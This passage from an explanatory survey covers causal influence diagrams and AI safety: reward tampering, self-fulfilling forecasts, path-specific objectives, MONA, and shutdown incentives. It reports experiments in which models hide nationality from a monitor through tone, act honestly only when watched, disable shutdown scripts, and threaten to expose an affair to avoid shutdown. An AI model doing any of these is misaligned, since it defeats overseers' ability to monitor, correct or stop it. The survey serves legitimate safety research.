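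The value of an observation can also depend on how much information the system can pass from an earlier decision to a later one. In one example, there are two hidden random bits, and a coin determines which one the system sees. At its first decision, the system sees the coin and that bit, and leaves a message. At its second, it reads the message and must name a position and the bit there, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. If the message can carry two bits, it can give both the position and its contents, so the system doesn't need to see the coin again. If the message can carry only one bit, the system can still score 1 every time by using the message for the contents and reading the position from the coin. Without the coin, the best average score is 0.75, which it can get, for instance, by always naming the first position and guessing its contents when it saw the other bit. The coin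 is therefore worth 0.25 with the one-bit message and nothing with the two-bit message, although the graph is the same. Carey and colleagues use limits of this kind in their proof so that earlier decisions can't make the observation unnecessary.

Lee and Bareinboim (2020) give the strongest known test for diagrams with forgetting. The test shows that an observation has no value only if several conditions hold. One is, roughly, that once we know a decision and its remaining observations, knowing the rule behind the decision gives no further information about the utility. The coin example violates this condition because, if the second decision is "heads", the chance that it is right depends on whether the system copied its note or ignored it.

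Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for a wide class of graphs. Suppose that the condition fails for every observation in a graph, that every decision can affect the utility, and that every observation is requisite. Then each observation has value for some set of probabilities. They don't settle whether the test's other conditions are also necessary. If those conditions aren't necessary, the test fails to rule out some harmless information links, and an analyst who relied on it would sometimes suspect a system of using information that could never help it. Lee and Bareinboim proved that any observation their test rules out is worthless, so the test can't lead an analyst to dismiss useful information.

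## How do the diagrams explain reward tampering and manipulation?

Designers want a system to leave some things alone even if changing them would raise its utility. A robot could get more reward by rewriting the program that computes the reward. A forecaster could become more accurate by bringing about what it forecasts, and a website could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. In a causal influence diagram, all three problems appear as a path from the decision to the utility through a variable that the designers want to protect, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on that variable. The remedies all compute the utility as if the decision had no effect on the protected variable.

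| Problem | Path that can raise the utility | What the remedy assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | action → reward function → reward | The reward function stays as it is now |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | answer → readers → event → score | Nobody reads the answer |
| Manipulation | posts → opinion → clicks | The user's opinion takes its natural course |

### Rewriting the reward function

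In an ordinary MDP the reward function never changes, so nothing the agent does can count as tampering with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds two variables to the diagram. The implemented reward function is the program that computes the reward at each step, and the intended reward function describes what the user wants. Both the agent's actions and the user's corrections can change the program. The agent tampers with the implemented reward function by breaking the conditions under which the user expects the two functions to match, for example by editing the program or dodging a correction.

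In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants only diamonds, so the intended values are a = 1 and b = −1. The program mistakenly starts with a = −1 and b = 1. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares let the agent itself flip the sign of a or b.

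Suppose there is one diamond and one rock. An agent that accepts the correction and gathers the diamond gets 1 per step. An agent that sets both numbers to 1 and gathers both objects gets 2 per step. Given enough time, an agent that tampers therefore gets the most reward. The designers wanted the agent to get reward through the path action → state → reward, but it gets more through action → reward function → reward.

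The remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite their own code. At each step, the agent predicts where a plan would lead and judges the predicted states by the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

where S is the state, Θₖ is the reward function in place at step k, and m is the last step. The present action comes too late to affect Θₖ. Judged by the program's initial numbers, gathering both objects is worth −1 + 1 = 0 per step, and gathering only the rock is worth 1. Judged by the corrected numbers, gathering both is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and gathering only the diamond is worth 1. Setting a and b to 1 gains nothing in either case.

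This remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, can replace the incentive to change the reward function with an incentive to preserve it. The reward function may change later, and the agent will then choose its actions by the new one. An agent that takes this into account will avoid the user, because a correction would lead it to gather the diamond, worth −1 under its present function, instead of the rock, worth 1. The diagram shows this incentive as a path from the action to the next reward function, then to the next action, and from there to a state that the present function evaluates.

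The agent can instead plan as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions. It then expects to gather the rock whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. When the user corrects the program, the agent switches to the diamond. Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one version for every purpose. An agent that protects its reward function also protects it from accidents, but one that ignores future changes lets the user make corrections. The choice between them also matters for shutdown.

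Even the second version depends on two assumptions. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail if other agents could read the agent's program, since the agent might then gain by rewriting the program to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that anticipates future changes also needs its reward function to carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise it might tamper just to learn something from the user's reaction.

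A more basic limitation is that the present reward function may be wrong. The agent gathers rocks until the user corrects the function, and it doesn't prepare for the correction, though it could easily foresee it. So it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out.

An agent can prepare for corrections if it treats them as evidence about what the user wants. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, whose diagram has a direct arrow from preferences to reward, works this way. Another design uses the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the grid example, the agent can predict that the user would have corrected the program in that case, so it gathers the diamond.

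Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to get information, which could be harmful if the agent forcefully interrogated the user about their preferences. Unlike cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the safe-policy design doesn't need an assumption about how people's actions reflect what they want, but it may disregard a real correction because the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

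### Fooling the reward function

An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In a second grid example, the agent and the reward function receive only a view of the four squares near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, as if it had taped small pictures to its camera lens. Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't help, because the function hasn't changed. In the diagram, the path now runs from the action through the camera and the observation to the reward.

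One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state instead of from what the camera shows. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens needs to know the diamond is fake to predict what it will see when the picture comes off, so an accurate estimate doesn't count it as a real diamond. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's estimates correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent might also gain by altering the model that produces its estimates. To prevent this, it has to plan as if it will always use its current model.

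A reward could also depend on everything the agent has seen and done. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, rewarding the agent only for following that policy removes the incentive to fool the camera. But designers who knew such a policy could program it directly. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward and how to prevent side effects. They derive their results from diagrams and worked examples, and say the next step is to run tests on practical learning algorithms.

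In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. METR doesn't analyse the incident with a causal diagram, but in such a diagram the agents could be seen as looking for a path to a high score through the scorer instead of through the task.

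### Predictions that cause their own outcome

Customers may withdraw their money from a bank if they expect it to fail, and the withdrawals may make it fail. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.95 if a trusted AI system announces that it will, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The system scores 1 if its prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected score is 0.95 for announcing failure and 0.9 for announcing survival, so the system's best policy is to announce failure. Doing so raises the expected score by only 0.05 but makes the bank nine and a half times as likely to fail.

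Now suppose the designers score the prediction by what would happen if nobody read it. In that case, the bank fails with probability 0.1 whatever the system predicts. Predicting failure scores 0.1 on average and predicting survival scores 0.9, so the system predicts survival.

Asking for a probability doesn't remove the problem. If the bank has a 0.1 chance of failing without a panic and a 0.95 chance with one, and customers panic only when the published probability of failure is above 0.5, then 0.1 and 0.95 are both correct once published. With squared error, the expected penalty for a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 0.1 and about 0.05 for 0.95. The system therefore scores better by causing the run on the bank, because the outcome is easier to predict when the bank will almost certainly fail.

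In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a way to train an oracle, meaning an AI system that can only answer questions, on the world where nobody reads its answers. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle produces an answer, and with some small probability an "erasure" follows. In an erasure, no person sees the answer, and an automated program waits for the event and scores the prediction. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is therefore

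I × score(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. With squared error, the best answer is the expected outcome given an erasure. An answer that persuades its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when it has readers.

In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw this oracle with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The answer still affects the first copy, but the score depends only on the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning.

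With real erasures, the design has practical limits. The automated program must be able to check the answer and be safe from manipulation itself. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment during erasures, even though nobody has read the prediction. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

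A more serious problem is that the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when the prediction was erased unread, but not when people read it. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

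*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this objection to counterfactual questions in general, since anyone who reads the answer is no longer in the world it describes. The paper favors answers that stay correct after people read them. But there are usually several such answers, like 0.1 and 0.95 for the bank, and choosing one affects what happens. The counterfactual question at least has a single answer, 0.1, which also stays correct when published.

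Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that are unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. This wouldn't save the bank, because the oracle can start a run just by answering "yes" when asked whether the bank will fail. They accept this, and warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are those whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Setting the user's opinion aside

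It is hard to find a better reward function for a website that changes its users' opinions, because someone would have to decide which political opinions to reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a variable delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose giving the system no incentive to influence delicate variables.

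Their path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate variable. For an action a, it is

E[U with Z set to Z(ā)]

where U is the utility, Z is the delicate variable, and Z(ā) is the value Z would have had under a default action ā. For the website in the previous section, Z is the user's opinion, and the default is to show apolitical posts, which leave the user moderate. With the opinion held at "moderate", political posts get a click with probability 0.4 and apolitical posts with probability 0.5, so the website shows apolitical posts. Scored on all its clicks, it would have shown political posts and got 0.7.

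Political posts can still polarise people in the real world, but the new objective doesn't reward the website for the extra clicks that result. The diagram of this objective has no arrow from posts to opinion, so by the path test the website has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. The website also gets no reward for keeping opinions constant. If someone becomes polarised for other reasons, it can adapt its posts to the change.

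Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a small simulation in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can get through only by pushing the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person as still on the path whatever the agent does, takes the long way and gets 1.

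The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When this happened, it took the short way, because the person was already in the river. Its average reward rose to 1.43. If a push also carried a penalty of 11, this agent would average 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent that always pushes.

They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and users became more interested in the topics they were shown. The researchers treated these interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to make users more likely to return. Every ten steps, the training process replaced the worst recommenders in a population with copies of the best. The path-specific versions changed only the score used for this selection,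 which they calculated from an estimate of how users' interests would have developed naturally instead of from their present interests.

The researchers tried three estimates:

- the users' interests at the start
- their interests if the recommender had chosen articles at random
- their interests if each user's favourite topic had become slightly more popular at each step

All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two, and none added more than 15% to training time. An earlier method, which keeps moving recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but increased it in the end.

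The choice of natural course can change which posts the objective favours. If the user of the political website would have become polarised anyway, and apolitical posts still get clicks half the time, then the same objective favours political posts, by 0.7 to 0.5. Using this objective therefore requires knowing how opinions would have developed without the website's influence. The estimate also must not depend on the website's own choice of posts, since that would restore the path through opinion.

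When a decision has effects over several steps, experiments alone usually can't measure the path-specific effect. For example, today's posts may bring a user back tomorrow, and that visit leads both to more clicks and to a change of opinion. To calculate the objective, the designers would have to count clicks as if the user had returned, but treat the user's opinion as if the user had not. No real user can both return and stay away, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

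Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases of their method. In current-reward-function optimisation, for example, the reward function is the delicate variable, and its natural course is to stay as it is.

### Approval in place of long-term reward

Path-specific objectives require designers to know which variable to protect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where they don't. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. It targets hacks in which an early action sets up a later one.

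Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it with only the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, another AI system or a research team, but must not base this estimate on what the action actually led to. The system can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

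The researchers trained systems with both methods, using the same rewards, on three tasks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the program easy to write. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, although the measured reward was lower. The task is less natural because the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

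The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched nationality every time and matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

The ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality was causing its decisions. The MONA model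 did about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The researchers also once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality. The task is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

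In the third task, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole. It got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. The MONA agent, which looked only one step ahead and got its approval from a policy that did the task properly, pushed in one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do well, but even with large errors, some planning length gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

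Hacking came back when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing the approval score on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The system learned to signal nationality to this copy through the tone of its summary. The approval score had put the later decision back on a path from the rewritten application to the reward.

Causal diagrams support only a small part of the case for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that an ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent can have one only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. So it may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. It can also use single-step hacks, such as writing a program that just looks up the expected answer to each test.

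The theorem doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a longer hack. The first step of a hack might earn high approval for other reasons, and the agent could then complete the rest by accident. The researchers couldn't prove that shorter planning always makes hacks less likely, because planning further ahead doesn't always increase the total reward. In one of their examples, an agent gets a total of 91 when it looks one step ahead and −91 when it looks two steps ahead. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks found through active search during training, so the case for MONA rests mostly on this judgement and the three experiments.

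### What the remedies cost

All these methods give up some measured performance. The political website loses 0.2 clicks per post, and the agent seeking the ice cream gets 1 instead of 10. In these examples the loss is intended, but MONA can also exclude good strategies that are hard to understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on present systems and recommend closer monitoring instead, because they expect that people can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

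Path-specific objectives also depend on a correct diagram. Suppose political posts make users angry as well as polarised, and angry users click more. If the diagram has no variable for anger, holding opinion fixed leaves the website with an incentive to make people angry. Adding the variable helps only if someone can measure it, and beliefs and moods are hard to measure. The diagram also doesn't determine which variables deserve protection, which is an ethical question.

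Even a correct diagram doesn't rule out harm as a side effect. Suppose a moderate user clicks on political posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. With opinion held at "moderate", political posts now have the higher click probability, 0.6 against 0.5. The website therefore shows them and polarises the user, although it has no incentive to cause polarisation. In the recommender experiment, users' interests drifted even when the articles were completely random, because people became more interested in whatever they saw.

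Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore require a delicate variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But there is no general method for proving that a variable is stable, though a single counterexample is enough to show that it isn't.

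## When will a system accept being shut down?

The grid agent in the previous section could have a reason to avoid its user, because a correction would change what it gathered. Switching a system off is a more drastic correction. A stopped system can't pursue anything, so many goals would give it a reason to keep running. This reason isn't always decisive. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system may have several goals, and one could be to respect what people want.

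Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a causal influence diagram to work out when a human can safely rely on an off switch. It has a path through five variables:

first action → instruction → response → shutdown → benefit

The system chooses its first action before the human decides whether to stop it, and chooses its response afterwards. The instruction H is 0 if the human asks the system to shut down and 1 otherwise. The shutdown variable S is 0 if the system and any copies or helper programs it has started have all stopped. The benefit U is the human's utility, which may differ from the reward used in training. A utility of zero represents a neutral outcome. The diagram can also have other arrows, such as one directly from the first action to the benefit.

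### Three ways to fail

The paper's main example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose that a conversation is worth 1 to half of the users and −3 to the other half, that users know which half they are in, and that stopping is worth 0 (these numbers differ slightly from the paper's). A chatbot that lets users make up their own minds and stops when they ask gives an average benefit of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

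The chatbot could ignore the instruction, for example by opening a new window when the user closes the old one. It could also respond correctly and still fail to shut down if it has already launched a copy of itself elsewhere, so the diagram has separate variables for the response and the shutdown.

A subtler chatbot would obey every instruction but influence which ones it gets, by persuading unhappy users to stay. It could also make its shutdown harmful, for example by encrypting a user's files so that only it can open them.

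### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define three conditions that rule out these failures:

- The system is obedient if P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, which means that it is certain to shut down if the human asks.
- The human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever E[U | o] < E[U with S set to 0 | o], where o is what the human observes. The system must ensure this with probability one.
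- The system is cautious if E[U with S set to 0] ≥ 0, which means that shutting it down does no harm on average.

Dropping any one of them can make the chatbot harmful:

| What the chatbot does | Obedient? | Vigilant users? | Cautious? | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves users alone and stops when asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Carries on when asked to stop | No | Yes | Yes | −1 |
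| Persuades everyone to stay, but would stop if asked | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |
| Locks users' files, so that stopping costs them 4 | Yes | Yes | No | −1 |

In the last three rows every conversation continues, so the average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. The users with locked files are still vigilant, because they get −3 if the conversation continues and would get −4 from a shutdown.

Obedience is defined using an intervention because a system that prevents people from asking it to stop never gets a chance to disobey. No user asks the persuasive chatbot to stop, so it would never have disobeyed, even if it would ignore such a request. The intervention do(H=0) covers the case where someone does ask. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version of obedience, which covers only the instructions people actually give.

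The three conditions together guarantee that the human's expected benefit is at least zero. The proof, which Carey sets out in full in his thesis, divides the situations that the human might observe into two groups. In the first, shutting down would be better than continuing. A vigilant human then asks for shutdown and an obedient system stops, so the human gets exactly the benefit of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Averaging over both groups gives

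E[U] ≥ E[U with S set to 0] ≥ 0

where the second inequality is caution. Without caution, the human still does at least as well as under shutdown, but shutdown may be terrible. The users with locked files get −1 on average, which is better than −4.

The guarantee doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. A system could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it if the overall effect were beneficial. In this respect the conditions are weaker than *corrigibility*, the older idea of a system that accepts correction. Nate Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility in 2015 and required that the system not even attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern the system's behavior and its consequences, so an evaluator can test them without knowing the system's intentions.

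### Stopping without being told

A system can also stop at the right times without obeying anyone. For example, a chatbot could trick every user into giving the opposite of the instruction they would otherwise have given, and then do the opposite of what they say. It would stop for exactly the users it would harm, so the average benefit is again 0.5. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it always stops when the human's observations imply that stopping is better. A system that is both shutdown aligned and cautious has the same guarantee of benefit, and nobody has to supervise it.

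The difference appears when users' preferences change. Suppose users now care only about getting what they ask for, so that a conversation is worth 1 if they asked for it and −1 if they asked to stop. The contrary chatbot continues only with the half of users who asked it to stop, so the average benefit is −0.5, and switching it off would be better.

Carey and Everitt prove that this weakness is general. A system does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Shutdown alignment alone does not guarantee that a system will do at least as well as shutdown under these changes.

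### Training for the three conditions

If a system expects a reward of 10 for carrying on and 0 for being switched off, lowering the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% raises its expected reward from 5 to 9. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this, which Thorstad reviews. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed than pressed, or vice versa, will try to bring about the outcome it expects to be better.

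One assumption is that the agent cares about outcomes and not about whether it interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad suggests considering preferences that depend on the instruction given. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Such a dog is obedient, though it might still learn to eat where he can't see it.

*Utility indifference*, the earliest of the methods that Carey and Everitt compare, gives the system no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown instruction. If the system receives one, it also gets the reward it can expect to lose, which is 10 here. It therefore chooses its first action to maximise E[R | H=1], where R is the reward for its task, as if nobody could ever tell it to shut down.

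A system trained to plan only for the case where it carries on doesn't prepare to be shut down. Suppose that launching a copy of itself would add 2 to its task reward, but nobody could shut the copy down. The system launches the copy, because it gives no weight to what happens if it is shut down.

*Causal indifference* makes the system plan for both cases. It maximises

E[R | do(H=1)] − k × P(S≠0 | do(H=0))

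where k is a large penalty for failing to shut down. If k is 10, launching the copy adds 2 to the first term and takes 10 off the total through the second, so the system doesn't launch it. The interventions cut the arrow from the first action to the instruction, which makes this a path-specific objective. The system gains nothing by influencing the instruction, but has to be able to follow it.

Neither method gives the system a reason to keep the overseer informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the first action brings in more task reward but manipulates the overseer as a side effect. Both kinds of system take it, so the overseer sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown. The average benefit is −0.25, compared with 0 for shutting down.

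In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the system shares the human's utility. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system is shutdown aligned if it can work out the human's values, it knows what the human has observed, it controls its own shutdown, and the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

They also show that a system can do badly if it misunderstands people. In their example, an operator wants one of three things, and the system can gain slightly from an action that may distort the operator's report. A CIRL system takes that action and then corrects for the distortion it expects. It averages a little over 2/3 if its theory of the distortion is right, but about −2/3 if the theory is wrong. A system that leaves the operator alone and follows the report gets 2/3 either way.

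Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward subject to all three conditions, so it satisfies them whenever some policy can. But an engineer would need the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution. An engineer who had that function could train the system to maximise it directly, and the off switch would be much less useful.

| Method | Obedience | Vigilance and caution |
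|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only for instructions people actually give, and only if the first action leaves it able to obey | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if any policy can obey | Assumed |
| CIRL | No, but it stops when stopping is better if it knows the human's values | Not guaranteed |
| Constrained optimisation | Yes | Yes, given the human's true utility |

### Learning under a supervisor's overrides

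Some training methods produce indifference to interruption without anyone designing a special reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study MDPs in which a supervisor, or an accident, can replace the action that the policy picks with a different one. They compare four algorithms:

- Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it.
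- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the action its own policy picks will follow.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, including any override.
- Evolution strategies try out variations of a policy and favour those with more total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that the first two converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode their actions, provided they keep trying every action in every situation. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but ignores the one that might happen now, and for some problems it has no stable solution to converge to. Evolution strategies search for the policy that gets the most reward with the overrides in place.

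In one test, an agent crossed a grid where a supervisor might stop it unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone, although some runs of virtual Sarsa wavered late in training. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it.

The drawback of an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's interference is that it also ignores damage to itself, unless the designers present the damage as a change in the environment. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it.

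A third test added a supervisor who checked the agent in a simulation. The agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation, while the exploit earned 3 and 1. If the agent's policy would cheat in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. The agent chose whether to work in reality or in the simulation, but ended up in the other one 10% of the time.

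Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat and got caught, for an average reward of −2.6. Empirical Sarsa cheated in the simulation, for 0.6. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality, which gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, compared with 1.8 for honest work. Each algorithm learned the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt prefer the algorithms that got caught, because their failures alert the supervisor to the flaw in the reward.

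In their diagram of these problems, Langlois and Everitt draw an information link from the rule for overriding actions to the choice of policy. Kenton and colleagues redraw it so that each override comes after the action, which means the action can't depend on the result of the override. An optimal policy may still depend on how overrides work in general. Q-learning therefore departs from optimal behaviour when it ignores the off switch, and a test that assumes optimal policies would not predict this.

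### Do language models comply?

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues covers thirteen models. According to Thorstad's account of it, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept answering questions in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

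Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test with a stricter measure, which counted a model as compliant only if its next step was to request the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. It often tried to submit its answers early or to read the shutdown script. When the prompt warned it of a possible shutdown and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84%, but in some of the remaining runs it tried to disable or rename the script.

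The researchers then told the model that shutdown took precedence over the maths and that it should keep requesting problems. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they also told the model that a newer one would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with these prompts, in 500 runs each. All three models complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths.

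Researchers at Google DeepMind conclude that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the test is poor evidence of a drive to survive. In a third of its non-compliant runs without the warning, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A commenter on their post objects that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish. The commenter thinks explicit instructions outweigh that reasoning for now, but that developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut. Someone replied that the results can be explained by a model avoiding shutdown to finish the task in front of it, without a general tendency to preserve itself.

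The diagram supports the reply's account of what the test shows. The model can't submit its answers after shutting down, so shutdown lies on a path from its response to its score on the maths. The model can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on shutdown even if it has no interest in surviving. Moving the shutdown to the end removes the path, so both sides would expect full compliance in that version. But the commenter's worry doesn't depend on a wish to survive, since most long tasks have a path of this kind. Obedience is also a matter of behaviour, so a model that disables the shutdown script because of a confusing prompt is disobedient in that situation whatever its motive.

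Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this shows they would resist when resisting would cause a catastrophe. The maths test was a single task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He adds that Google DeepMind's prompts eliminated resistance. But those prompts weren't tried on Grok 4, and zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

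Both tests concern obedience. Thorstad also describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In the diagram, this threat is an attempt to influence the instruction, and even a perfectly obedient system could make such an attempt.

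### The vigilant overseer

Vigilance is the hardest of the three conditions to secure, because it depends on a person as well as on the system. Under the definition, whether continuing is better than stopping depends on what the system will actually do, not on what the human believes it will do. So someone who trusts a false report isn't vigilant if a correct weighing of the evidence favours stopping.

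Suppose 90% of a system's plans are worth 1 and the other 10% are worth −20, but its reports describe them all as safe. Continuing is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, so a vigilant overseer has to stop every plan and gets 0. If the reports identified the bad plans, the overseer could stop only those and would get 0.9 on average. An overseer who always asks for shutdown is vigilant without any information, but the system is then of little use.

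How much a lapse matters depends on how much harm it allows. If the chatbot's unhappy users fail to ask for shutdown a fraction q of the time, the average benefit is 0.5 − 1.5q, which is positive as long as q is below a third. If a conversation did them 3,000 units of harm instead of 3, q would have to be below 1 in 3,000. The chance of at least one lapse also grows with the number of occasions. An overseer who is vigilant 99% of the time, independently on each occasion, has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 occasions without a lapse.

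Carey and Everitt require certainty because any chance of a lapse makes the expected result arbitrarily bad under some human utility function. They suggest several aids, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training the system to explain the consequences of its plans, and using tools that inspect its internal workings to detect lies. They expect some existing methods to fall short of certainty, and don't say how close is close enough. The maths tests don't help answer this, because a script gave the instruction and no overseer had to notice that anything was wrong.

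A shutdown-aligned system would need less supervision, since it stops by itself when stopping is better. But it has to be right about what people want, and one reason for having an off switch is that the system might be wrong about that.

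## When is a decision unfair by a causal standard?

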